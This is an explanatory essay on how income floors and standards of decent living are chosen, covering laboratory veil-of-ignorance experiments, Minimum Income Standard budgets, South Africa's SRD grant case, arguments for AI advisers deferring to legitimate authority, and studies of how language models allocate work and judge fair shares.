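The experiments grew out of a philosophical dispute. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know what their own place in society would be. He argued that they would choose to make the worst-off people as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought people in a similar position would choose the highest average level of wellbeing. Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey put the question to real groups and published their first results in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987). *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) gives a full account.

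Each group consisted of five people, who were university students. The experiment went like this:

1. The students read about four principles and took a test on them. The principles were to maximise the lowest income, to maximise the average income, to maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a floor, and to maximise the average while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest.
2. Each student practised alone, choosing a principle four times and drawing a slip of paper that assigned an income. The researchers paid $1 for every $10,000 on the slip.
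3. The group discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. Members could propose other principles. A principle won only if the vote was unanimous.
4. The researchers picked a set of incomes that fitted the winning principle and assigned the five students to incomes at random. If the group hadn't agreed, they picked any set.

Students therefore had a reason to care about every position, since they might end up in it. The following incomes come from one of the practice problems. The averages are calculated here, assuming the five income classes are the same size.

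| | Society 1 | Society 2 | Society 3 | Society 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest income | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Lowest income | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average income | $21,600 | $20,000 | $21,200 | $18,200 |

Maximising average income selects Society 1, and maximising the lowest income selects Society 4. An income floor of $13,000 rules out Society 1, so the choice is Society 3, which has the highest average of those left. If the gap between the highest and lowest incomes can't exceed $15,000, the choice is Society 2.

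Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 (78%) wanted the highest average income above a guaranteed floor. Ten chose the highest average with no floor, and seven chose to limit the income gap. Only one chose Rawls's principle. In the recorded discussions, students said they didn't want anyone to go hungry, but they also wanted people to have a reason to work and a chance of getting rich.

The result held up when researchers in Poland, then under communist rule, ran the experiment with their own students. Nine of the 12 Polish groups that agreed on a principle chose a floor, as did all 14 comparable groups in North America. Seven other Polish groups failed to agree, while every North American group that needed a unanimous vote reached one. But the Polish experimenters had mistakenly called for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock.

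People who could have chosen no floor mostly chose one, in countries as different as Reagan's United States and communist Poland. This is good evidence that a floor appeals to people who disagree about much else, although students in three countries don't represent everyone and the sums of money were small.

### How high the floor should be

The groups that chose a floor set it from $2,000 to $24,000 a year. The median was $12,000, above the $10,000 that the researchers used as a rough poverty line. In North America the average floor was between $10,000 and $11,500 at each site, but in Poland it was almost $20,000.

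The floor that groups chose did not change significantly when the researchers raised the stakes, presented payments as losses, or removed every mention of justice. Members' attitudes to redistribution explained 44% of the variation between groups, and attitudes and location together explained 57%. Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that members reasoned impartially about the principle but bargained over the amount.

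The wide range of floors also makes the agreement on the principle a little less impressive, because two groups could vote for the same principle and want completely different societies. In the practice problem, a floor of $12,000 selects Society 1, as having no floor would, while a floor of $15,000 selects Society 4, as Rawls's principle would. One student warned the group that a very high floor was much like maximising the lowest income. This doesn't explain away the result, because more than half of the floors were between $10,000 and $14,000. But knowing that 78% of groups want a floor tells an official very little about where to set it.

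A later American experiment found a similarly wide range. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker adapted the design for 94 groups with 470 members in total, who were mostly young but aged from 18 to 78. The groups' floors ranged from $0 to $50,000 and averaged $27,074. Prices had risen since the 1980s, so the averages aren't comparable.

### What a unanimous vote can hide

In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, 76 groups had to agree unanimously on a principle and did so, but in only 20 of them was that principle every member's own first choice. The researchers asked students to rank the principles several times, so we can track the views of those who preferred a different one.

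| First choice | At the start | Just before the discussion | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average above a floor | 57% | 58% | 70% |
| Highest average, no floor | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| Limit on the gap | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| Highest possible lowest income | 10% | 7% | 4% |

The discussion changed some people's minds. It also seems to have made students surer of their views, since the number who felt sure or very sure of their ranking rose from 311 to 350 out of 413. But after the vote, three in ten still preferred another principle to the floor they had accepted.

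People often genuinely accept a rule they wouldn't have picked, so "the group agreed" can overstate how many people share a view. If a tenth of the population favoured Rawls's principle, the chance that five people picked at random would all favour it is one in 100,000, so we should expect almost no unanimous votes for it, however sincerely its supporters believe in it.

In *Doing Rawls Justice*, Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003) asked participants to advise an imaginary society to which they didn't belong. Each participant rated nine income distributions from 0 to 10. Across the distributions, average income ranged from $32,000 to $55,000, and the richest fifth had between two and nine times as much as the poorest fifth. The researchers also varied what they told participants about poverty and about how much merit determined income.

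Most participants considered several things at once, including equality, total income, need and merit. A considerable minority gave priority to the worst off in the way Rawls recommends. Participants' sex and race also affected how they weighed the principles. Unlike in the group experiment, nobody had to bargain or stood to gain, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to the unanimity rule. But if a model were trained only on the groups' final votes, its training data would contain almost no evidence of the minority who prioritized the worst off.

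The MIS can hide disagreement in a different way. An item stays in the budget unless the group agrees to change it, so a group that splits evenly over the car leaves it in. This favours whatever the 2024 groups decided. There is a good case for the rule, since a budget that changed whenever a few participants felt strongly would be useless for tracking living standards. But an unchanged item adds the same amount to the budget whether the whole group supports it or only half does.

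Passing disputes from group to group helps limit the influence of any one group or participant. One Irish group wanted to raise older people's allowance for charitable donations from €2 a week to €10, because they felt ashamed to refuse collectors from the local sports club. Later groups settled on €8. In the UK, more than 160 groups have taken part since 2008, so no single forceful participant could have shaped the budget.

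### Who does the talking

A group can also reach agreement because some of its members say little. To study this, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker varied the number of women in groups of five from none to all, and had some groups decide by majority vote and others unanimously.

Under majority rule, women who were outnumbered spoke much less than the men in their group. The gap was smaller when women were in the majority or when the group had to be unanimous, probably because a majority can ignore a quiet minority, while a group that needs everyone's vote has to find out what each member thinks.

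The decision rule also affected what women talked about. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Nicholas Goedert analysed the same discussions in *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*. Under majority rule, women mentioned children, families and people in need more often in groups with more women. Under unanimity, the number of women made almost no difference.

There are signs that this also changed the floor. Among mixed groups that used majority rule, those with more women than men set the floor about $3,600 higher. That estimate comes from only 31 groups and wouldn't pass the stricter statistical test that many researchers prefer. Among groups that had to be unanimous, the difference was a negligible $87.

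The choice of participants still mattered when groups were unanimous. In these groups, a liberal majority was associated with a floor about $8,300 higher. This fits the earlier finding that attitudes to redistribution affect the level of the floor.

The budget groups also work by consensus, which probably helps people who are outnumbered. The Irish researchers go further by having men and women meet separately at first. The UK researchers mix people from different social and ethnic backgrounds, and these experiments give them a reason to check the political mix too, particularly if a government will use the result.

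### Who isn't in the room

The argument about braiding shows why it matters who takes part. If the mother hadn't been there, the group might have called braiding a luxury and moved on. Some people's needs never come up because the researchers deliberately leave them out.

The MIS is for people in reasonably good health. It doesn't cover the extra costs of disability or of living somewhere remote, and the main calculations leave out families who share a home with other adults. The Irish budget covers household types that make up 85% of all households. Blackwell and colleagues therefore acknowledge that someone with more than the MIS may still not have an acceptable standard of living, though someone with less is unlikely to have one.

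The researchers can partly fix this by running more groups. They have already produced separate budgets for London, rural England and remote parts of Scotland, and could use the same method with disabled people. People who can't take part in a long discussion, such as some of those with severe cognitive disabilities whom Davies worries about, would be harder to include because someone would have to speak for them.

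The groups also don't have to choose between different people's needs, which is a more important gap when deciding who gets what. Each group, such as pensioners or parents, decides only what people like themselves need, and nobody has to say which taxes should rise to pay for the holiday or the car. Participants do try to keep costs down and often reject things as too expensive, but it is easier to agree that every household should have something than to agree which household should have it first.

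### Whether scarcity changes the standard

Sen and Nussbaum distrust satisfaction as a measure of well-being because people can adapt to deprivation. Groups that deliberate could adapt in the same way, and agree on a lower standard of living because their members have stopped expecting a better one.

Something like this may have happened in Ireland. Older people's budgets used to include several paid activities, such as exercise classes, a weekly swim, and bridge and bowls clubs. The latest groups thought this was unrealistic for someone living on the state pension. They kept one exercise class a week, replaced the clubs with an active retirement group, and suggested walking as a free alternative. These and other changes cut a single older person's social budget by about €31 a week.

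As a result, the pension now looks more generous. In 2025 a single older person in a city who relied on the means-tested pension had 97% of what the standard required. In 2026 such a person has €342 a week and needs €315. If the groups had not changed the social budget, the standard would have required about €346, and the pension would still have fallen short. The researchers judged the pension against a standard that the groups had lowered partly because of the pension.

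Some of the cuts had other causes. About €10 of the €31 came from replacing a daily newspaper with a weekend one, and participants may have thought the old list was excessive. The same groups added a holiday abroad and raised the allowance for odd jobs around the home from €360 to €500 a year, so they weren't timid in general. Across all households, the cost of the Irish budget has risen by 23.6% since 2020, slightly less than prices in general. There is therefore no sign that expectations have collapsed, but the reasoning about the pension is still circular. The researchers tell participants that the budget describes what people should have, regardless of what they can afford. A facilitator could remind them of this when someone mentions the size of the pension.

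In the UK, scarce public services have pushed the budget up. Groups added £200 a year for health services in 2024 because of long waits for the National Health Service (NHS), and extended this to pensioners in 2026. According to Loughborough University's *Difficulty accessing socially rented homes means some families need close to £8,000*, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation sees a pattern of the public increasingly doubting that it can rely on the state for housing and health care. People who expect less from public services need more money to get the same things privately.

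The groups haven't applied this reasoning consistently. Participants said it was very hard to find an NHS dentist, yet they still budgeted for NHS charges. They treated social housing as unobtainable and NHS dentistry as merely hard to get, though it isn't obvious that their availability differs so much.

An official who adopts a public standard should therefore keep the groups' reasons along with their numbers. If a government built enough social housing, the reason for including private rents would disappear, and the official would know to ask for a new budget. A model given only the figure of £31,500 or £77,400 would have no basis for detecting when the figure had gone out of date.

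### The three claimants under the UK budget

Suppose A, B and C are single, working-age adults who rent privately, and their incomes are after tax. The MIS for such a person is about £2,094 a month, far above the fictional official line of £1,200. All three have incomes below the MIS, including C, who has no known unmet need.

| Claimant | Monthly income | Shortfall from the MIS | Income with the £300 payment |
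|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,500 | £594 | £1,800 |
| B | £950 | £1,144 | £1,250 |
| C | £1,800 | £294 | £2,100 |

A's real shortfall is £994, because the MIS leaves out the £400 that A spends on disability costs. If the claimants owned their homes outright, the standard would fall to about £1,501 a month. C would then have enough, and A would be £1 short before disability costs and £401 short after them.

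If they do rent, C is the only one the payment would lift over the line. An official who used the MIS and tried to get as many people as possible to the line would give the money to C, the healthiest and richest of the three. It's hard to believe any of the groups would have wanted that. They decided what the budget should contain, and so how much it should cost, but nobody asked them how to weigh one person's shortfall against another's. The laboratory groups didn't settle this either, because their principle guarantees everyone the floor and doesn't cover what to do when there isn't enough money for that.

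The researchers don't present the MIS as a poverty line or a rule for allocating benefits. An AI adviser that used it as an allocation rule would have to get the weights from elsewhere. Researchers could get them from future groups by describing people like A, B and C and asking participants who should be paid first.

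## Whose standard an AI adviser should defer to

If nobody has given an AI adviser a rule for choosing between standards A and B, it could use the one it judges better. Or it could defer, which means applying a standard because a person or body entitled to set it has done so. To defer, the adviser needs to know who is entitled to set the standard. The main candidates are the law, the official who asks, the claimant, a deliberating public, the best philosophical theory, and the judgement of the model or its developer.

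### Six candidates

Legislators have a strong claim to set the rules of a benefit scheme because voters chose them and can remove them. A statute also applies to everyone in the same position, and claimants can read it and challenge it in court. But laws often lack the detail an adviser needs. A hardship fund for residents "in greatest need" has no rule for weighing A's confinement against B's hunger. Laws can also go out of date or conflict with a higher law, such as a constitution.

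The official who asks the question usually has delegated power to decide, answers to a manager, and may have met the claimant. These are good reasons for a model to follow the official's instructions about running the scheme, but weaker reasons to adopt the official's private view of hardship, which nobody authorised. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, compares several things an AI system could follow, including instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. He points out that people's intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful even when clearly expressed. For example, an official who thinks disabled people exaggerate might want a ranking that ignores A's £400 of disability costs, regardless of the scheme's rules.

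A knows better than any official what confinement is like, and has to live with the decision. But other people provide the money, and B and C want it too. If the adviser followed each claimant's own standard, it could easily conclude that all three should get the single payment. Gabriel adds that something can be in a person's interest without that person being entitled to it, and repeats Sen's warning about adaptive preferences. Watching what claimants do instead of asking them wouldn't help much, since many different aims can explain the same behaviour.

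Members of the public pay for benefits and may need them one day, and when they deliberate, they have to answer one another's objections. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, an essay about population ethics, argues that an answer gains standing by surviving that process, which a theorist's calculation skips. But nobody elected the groups behind the Minimum Income Standard, and other citizens never agreed to obey them. Their figure would have Parliament's authority if Parliament adopted it. A government also can't consult the public by asking a model what people would say, a practice Neuman (2026) calls "technocratic ventriloquism" in *Justice After Identity*.

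If a philosophical theory of the decent life is correct, we have reason to accept it even if it is unpopular. But it is hard to know which theory is correct. Philosophers still disagree about who should write the list of capabilities, and A comes first on one reasonable list while B comes first on another. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, adds that some values may be incommensurable, so that several choices are acceptable and none is best. If the harms of confinement and hunger are incommensurable, even the correct theory wouldn't rank A and B.

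The case for trusting a model's own judgement is that its training covers more moral argument than any official could read, and it has no income, class or family to protect. Rawls sought impartiality by having people ignore their own place in society. Neuman suggests that a model trained on the writing of many kinds of people might instead offer a "view from everywhere". He proposes testing this with invented societies, to see whether a model still protects the worst-off group when the groups have unfamiliar names, but he reports no results.

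Neuman also gives reasons for doubt. Affluent and literate people produce more of the text that models learn from, and developers then reward certain kinds of answer. Anyone who tries to correct this imbalance has to decide how much weight each group's views deserve, and he thinks there is no neutral way to do that. He concludes that models should only advise.

### The argument for deference

The argument against relying on the model or its developer goes like this:

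1. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life decent.
2. Power over people should rest on terms that they have authorised or could accept.
3. A developer has no authority to set those terms for everyone else.
4. So a model that helps to exercise such power should apply a standard that the people it binds have authorised.

Reasonable disagreement affects some parts of a standard more than others. Gabriel thinks disagreement about wellbeing is fairly narrow, since most people accept that things such as nutrition and shelter are central to it. As with Nussbaum's list, they disagree much more about where to set the threshold and how to weigh B's hunger against A's confinement. The argument therefore strongly supports deferring on thresholds and weights, but gives little support to deferring to a standard that gives hunger no weight.

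The claim about power comes from Rawls's idea of public reason. Citizens of a free society have different religions and philosophies, so when they use the state's power over one another, they should offer reasons that others could accept without changing them. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies this idea to AI systems that help decide who gets welfare or public housing. Gabriel argues that citizens should be able to find out which principles govern such a system, and to accept those principles despite their moral differences. He concludes that an organisation's private goals can't justify using AI in these settings. He also argues that developers have a duty to test their systems and explain in plain language how they perform.

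People can authorise a rule through Parliament that some claimants could never reasonably accept, and they might gladly accept a rule that nobody has enacted. Benefit rules also bind children and many migrants, who have no vote, so the case for applying the rules to them has to rest on what they could accept.

Tasioulas replies to Rawls that whether disagreement calls for respect, and what respect requires, are themselves ethical questions, so we can't avoid taking a stand on ethical truth. He is right, so the argument for deference starts from a moral claim and isn't neutral. But that claim is about who may decide, so people can accept it without first settling whether needs, capabilities or satisfaction matter most, just as people with opposite views on tax can accept the same election result.

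Someone might still ask why a model should follow a popular rule that ignores A's disability costs if a better-founded theory shows they should count. Neuman points out that strong public support for a discriminatory policy wouldn't make it just, and Nussbaum's example of a country that decides girls don't need schooling supports the same point.

These examples show that popular standards can be unjust, but not that whoever has a better theory may impose it through software. A philosopher who thinks a rule is wrong can publish, campaign or support a court case, and other people can respond. If a model deducts the £400 when the rules don't, officials can't respond because they don't know about it. Permission to override popular standards would also cover developers who are confident in bad theories. Still, the more unjust a rule is, the less it matters that the right people voted for it, and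 a rule that excluded claimants by race would deserve no deference, whoever had enacted it.

Whether a developer lacks authority may depend on whether companies are among the main institutions for which Rawls meant his principles. Philosophers disagree about this. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that some include only legally coercive institutions, while others look at how profoundly an institution affects people. The dispute matters more for a company's own chatbot than for a model used by a benefit office, because the office is a public institution on either view, and a standard built into the model affects how the office treats people.

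A government could hire a developer to propose a standard, as it hires economists. The developer would then have some authority, but only if the government was entitled to delegate the choice and knew it was doing so. Even without such a contract, developers have some influence, because their training shapes what a model does when its instructions don't cover a case. They can limit that influence by training the model to ask the official a question then instead of supplying a ranking.

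The argument also assumes that advising is a way of exercising power. A philosopher doesn't need anyone's permission to recommend Nussbaum's list in a book, and neither does a model that compares theories for a student. Advice becomes more like power when officials nearly always follow it, or when the same model serves every office in the country.

### Choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance

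Few people have voted on a principle for AI, but researchers can study which principles people might accept. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, used Rawls's veil of ignorance, his term for not knowing one's own place in society. They argue that a fair process should select the principles, rather than developers simply building in their own moral beliefs.

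In five online studies, 2,508 people each joined a group of four that harvested trees. The other three members were bots, although the researchers disclosed this only in the fourth study. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four positions, from severely disadvantaged to very productive. The participant then chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, which was either to help those who had started out worst off or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those who were already best placed. Some participants chose before they knew their position and others afterwards.

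| Study | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the worst off, behind the veil compared with knowing one's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | More participants | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | Participants harvested in a virtual world | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | Neutral names for the principles | No statistically significant difference |

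Odds are the number of people who chose a principle divided by the number who didn't. If half of the people who knew their position had chosen to help the worst off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did so. The first study's estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Some people who had chosen to help the worst off now had a selfish reason to switch. Of these people in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The veil didn't make people more likely to keep the other principle. Among those with a selfish reason to abandon it, 29% of the people who had chosen behind the veil kept it, compared with 33%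 of the others.

Participants behind the veil who chose to help the worst off often cited fairness as their reason. In the first study, such explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons.

In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer clear. With only 235 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Phrases such as "most disadvantaged" may also have influenced people's choices in the earlier studies.

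A benefit office couldn't use these results to decide how much is enough, because neither principle includes a threshold. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered a guaranteed floor as one of four principles, most groups chose it. What people choose behind a veil of ignorance therefore depends partly on the options researchers offer. The participants were also choosing for a game, so they didn't authorise anything for the people subject to a real benefits model. A legislature could still use such experiments as evidence of what its citizens might accept.

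### South Africa's R624 limit

Deference is harder when a court and a government disagree about the standard. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020, during the covid pandemic, and paid R350 a month to unemployed adults with no income. It now pays R370, about $23, to people aged 18 to 59 with "insufficient means". The income limit has changed several times, as Twala (2025) recounts in the High Court judgment on the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*.

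In 2021 the government set a limit of R595 a month, which it used only in appeals. In April 2022 it cut the limit to R350 and tightened other rules, and the number of approved applications fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. That August, after a civil society group took it to court, the government raised the limit to R624, then the food poverty line, which is roughly the cost of a minimal diet. By 2023 the line had risen to R760, but the limit was still R624.

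The South African Social Security Agency checks applicants automatically:

1. People apply online. They declare that they lack means and answer questions about the money they received in the past month, including gifts.
2. The agency looks for them in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid.
3. It checks with the banks how much money has entered each person's account that month, and refuses anyone above R624.
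4. If the databases and the bank disagree, the bank check prevails.
5. People can appeal online, but the regulations don't allow them to submit new evidence.

The bank check can't tell why money has arrived, so it counts loans, one-off gifts and cash that someone is holding for a relative. The check is simple automation, not a language model. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions aren't inherently unlawful but need monitoring, and that AI could bring the same risks to many other settings.

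The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled mostly in their favour. He held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, so one-off gifts don't count, and that "financial support" means regular money a person has a legal right to receive. He also ruled that the database checks, the bank checks, online-only applications and the ban on new evidence in appeals were invalid.

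He also struck down the R624 limit and the R370 payment. South Africa's constitution requires the state to widen access to social assistance over time, within its available resources, and the government had let both amounts lose value. Twala declined to set new amounts because he considered that the executive's job. He ordered ministers to draw up a plan that considered the cost of living, measures such as the food poverty line, and the need not to exclude anyone living in poverty.

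The government accepted that about 18.3 million people had too little income, but budgeted for 10.5 million. Twala concluded the barriers were there to save money. The Treasury said the barriers prevented fraud and waste, and that excluding gifts and loans from "income" could raise the cost by as much as R60 billion a year.

The appeal is partly about who has the right to decide. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury's lawyer accused the High Court of giving too little weight to the separation of powers. He estimated that expanding the grant would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, at the expense of other priorities. The agency's lawyer said about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with staff would cause "administrative paralysis". The claimants' lawyer replied that they wanted gradual increases, and that the Treasury had shown the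 court only the highest possible costs.

Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the claimants also said the database checks had a 33% error rate and 99% of appeals failed. A high failure rate among appeals could mean that most refusals were correct, but an appeal that excludes new evidence is a poor test of whether they were.

Twala gave the government permission to appeal his ruling, citing the case's "complexity and seriousness" (GroundUp, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The agency was still using the R624 limit and monthly bank checks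 when the court heard the appeal.

### When the official standard may be unlawful

Suppose an official at the agency asks an AI adviser about two invented applicants.

| Money received this month | Existing check | Under Twala's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| R200 in regular wages and a one-off gift of R500 | Refuse | Income is R200, which is low enough even under the old limit |
| R700 in regular wages | Refuse | Depends on the new limit, which the government hasn't set |

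An AI adviser would advise refusing both applicants if it followed only the agency's current practice, and might advise paying both if it followed its own view of justice. In either case it would not be deferring to the law as a whole, which includes the constitution and court rulings as well as the regulations.

The applicant with the gift is refused only because the agency counts every deposit as income. The adviser should tell the official this and explain that the High Court rejected that interpretation, though its ruling is under appeal. But the R624 limit still applies to the applicant with R700 in wages, because nobody with authority has replaced it. A model that used the R760 food poverty line instead would be setting a limit that even the judge declined to set.

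While the appeal continues, the adviser should report the result under the rule the agency must currently apply. It should also identify the applicants whose results would change if the government loses, and keep enough information for officials to reopen their cases. It shouldn't act on a guess about how the court will rule.

This caution can do harm. If Twala is right, the applicant with the gift may go without R370 for every month that similar money arrives, and back pay can't undo hunger. Wrongly refusing R370 to one hungry person does more harm than wrongly paying it, although the cost of wrong payments adds up across millions of people. That is a good reason for a court or minister to allow payments in the meantime, and the adviser should point out any such option. But a model shouldn't approve payments on its own initiative, because a model that acts on its own judgment could also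 withhold a lawful payment that it misclassified as unlawful.

The model should refuse to help an official use a rule that the courts have struck down in a final ruling, and explain that using it would break the law. It should also refuse an instruction that is obviously unlawful even if no court has ruled on it, such as an order to reject applicants of one race. In less obvious cases, it should raise its doubts with someone who can get legal advice, since models can be wrong about the law.

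### Different rules for different roles

When an AI adviser applies a threshold set in law, it should follow the law and the scheme's published rules, even if it could defend a better standard. People in the same position then get the same answer, and an appeal panel can check it. If the rules don't determine who comes first, the adviser should ask who has the authority to decide before it ranks anyone.

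Deferring to existing law makes little sense when a government is considering where to set an income limit. Telling a minister that the limit is R624 doesn't help them decide whether R624 is too low. The adviser should compare several standards and show who would gain, who would lose and what each would cost. In 2023, South Africa's social development department considered limits of R663, R945 and R1,417, as Damons reports, and the Treasury modelled the costs. An adviser could add what someone with each income would still have to go without, and whether groups of the public considered those things necessary.

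The minister, who answers to Parliament and voters, would still make the choice. If the minister asks the model which limit is best, it can answer, provided that it states the standard behind its answer and the best case against it. Economists and philosophers regularly give ministers such opinions. A model's opinion needs more caution because many departments may consult the same model, which could reduce the variety of advice ministers hear.

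A claimant's adviser should take the claimant's side. Someone helping B with an application doesn't have to ask whether A needs the money more, because it's the official's job to treat all applicants fairly. A model in this role should look for everything B is entitled to, start from B's own account of what matters, and make the strongest honest case. It could tell the South African applicant with the R500 gift to keep proof of where the money came from. It shouldn't help anyone hide regular wages, because the agency would then apply the law to false facts.

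One-sided help gives an advantage to claimants who can get it, which is a reason to offer it in person and by phone as well as online, since some of the poorest South Africans don't have a smartphone. If the agency and the claimant use the same model, both need to know which side it is working for in each conversation.

### Why a comparison of standards isn't neutral

Comparing several standards still involves taking sides, because somebody has to choose which ones to compare. The three UK claimants show how much the choice matters. The result for basic needs assumes that £300 would meet B's needs in full but not A's.

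| Standard and rule | Who comes first |
|---|---|
| Lowest income | B |
| As many basic needs as possible met in full | B |
| Short capability list of nourishment, getting about and social life | A |
| Lowest life satisfaction | C |
| As many people as possible lifted over the Minimum Income Standard | C |

An official who counted the rows would find B and C tied. Leaving out income would put C ahead, and leaving out satisfaction would put B ahead. A developer could therefore influence the decision by choosing which rows to include, without recommending anyone.

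Giving each standard equal space also suggests that they are equally good, but the two rules that put C first are poorly suited to a payment meant to relieve poverty. A model that left them out for that reason would again be relying on its own judgement. Blending the standards into one moderate recommendation would be no better because, as Neuman warns, a single moderate answer can conceal real disagreement.

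So a comparison can't be neutral, but it can show officials the judgements involved, which a bare recommendation to pay B doesn't do. Developers can reduce their own influence by taking the standards from enacted rules, options ministers have published, and budgets members of the public have agreed on. The model can list a reason for including each standard, and the official can add or remove standards. Tasioulas argues that taking part in decisions affirms people's status as free and equal citizens. That is a reason to publish the selection so that claimants can challenge it too.

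An official with 300 applications to assess won't read five rankings for each one. A council would do better to choose a rule once, after public debate, and give that rule to the model.

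## What standards language models apply now

If a council gives a model no rule, the model applies its own standard. Researchers have started to look for that standard by recording how models distribute things. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 had models assign paid work, judge shares of a treasure, and choose between treatments for patients with rare diseases. One found that models lean towards efficiency and another found that they lean towards equality, although the two studies tested several of the same models.

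### Sharing out paid work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) cast each of 20 language models as the mayor of a small town with a big project to finish. The mayor assigned tasks, one at a time, to 12 townspeople played by smaller language models. Whoever got a task earned a commission, even for a wrong answer, and everyone else earned nothing.

The tasks were maths problems and factual questions that take several steps to answer. The researchers arranged them in 63 sequences of 50, so that the same few townspeople did well throughout a sequence. A mayor who wanted the most correct answers for the least computing had to keep choosing those few, while one who wanted everybody to earn also had to give work to weaker townspeople.

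The study measures inequality with the Gini coefficient:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × mean of x)

Here xᵢ is the number of tasks person i has received and n is the number of people. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same number of tasks and close to 1 if one person in a large group has them all. Suppose four people get 20, 10, 5 and 5 tasks. The differences between people, counting each pair twice, add up to 100, and the denominator is 2 × 16 × 10 = 320, so the Gini coefficient is 0.31. The study's fairness score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, or 0.69 in this example.

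Return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of the computing that produced them. A mayor's score is fairness multiplied by return on investment.

| Who assigns the tasks | Score | Fairness | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| A rule that picks from those with the highest returns so far | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 |
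| DeepSeek-V3, the leading model | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Random choice | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the last model | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 |

(The scores don't exactly equal fairness times return, probably because they are averages over many sequences.)

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and the two simple rules beat all 20. General ability predicted the results poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for first in a popular chatbot ranking, came 19th.

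Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian, meaning that they put total output ahead of equality. The results partly support this, since every model shared out the work less equally than random choice did and got a better return. But no model's return was above 70, while a simple rule reached 122, so a mayor who cared only about efficiency could have done much better. Some models also relied too much on reputation. The prompt listed each townsperson's results on standard tests, and Grok 4's assignments followed those results closely (a correlation of 0.88) but had little to do with the returns people achieved (0.26). We can't tell from an unequal result alone whether a model prefers efficiency or has misjudged who is efficient.

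The score also contains a value judgement, because a mayor who doubles the return and halves the fairness leaves the score unchanged. The researchers instructed the models to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and showed them the Gini coefficient and the return after each assignment, but didn't tell them to accept that trade-off. A model can therefore score badly just because it weighs fairness and return differently from the researchers.

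### How large a share is acceptable

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people who had each judged ten divisions of a treasure. Each participant played one of four pirates sharing ten items, and learned what each item was worth to them and which ones they got. In one example, the whole treasure was worth $236 to the participant and their share was worth $73, which is more than a quarter. Some participants said whether they found their share acceptable, and others said whether they would keep it or swap with another pirate.

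The models gave the same yes-or-no answer as the matching person between 55% of the time (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% (Phi-4). Random guessing would match half the time. Size didn't help, since Phi-4 is one of the smallest models in the study. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, matched 61% of the time. Agreement was highest for very large and very small shares, which are also the cases where people agree with one another.

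The researchers chose divisions that met different tests of fairness. The table shows how often people and three of the models accepted each kind.

| What the division guarantees you | People | DeepSeek-70B | Phi-4 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You wouldn't prefer any other pirate's share | 81% | 82% | 97% | 100% |
| Your share is worth at least a quarter of the total | 66% | 58% | 64% | 47% |
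| One more item would bring you up to a quarter | 48% | 42% | 21% | 1% |
| Your share is worth at least the smallest of four piles, split as evenly as possible | 46% | 42% | 19% | 1% |
| Your envy of any other pirate would end if they lost one item | 39% | 34% | 22% | 4% |

Most models are much stricter than people about the weaker guarantees, though DeepSeek-70B is close to the human figures. The difference was clearest when participants saw only their own share. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all 60 shares worth at least a quarter, but only one of the 120 that fell somewhat short of that. People accepted 80% of the same 180 shares, so they must have accepted around 70% or more of those 120.

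When items can't be split, there is often no division that leaves everyone free of envy. Han and colleagues point out that a model that insists on such a division could block a deal that people would have been happy with.

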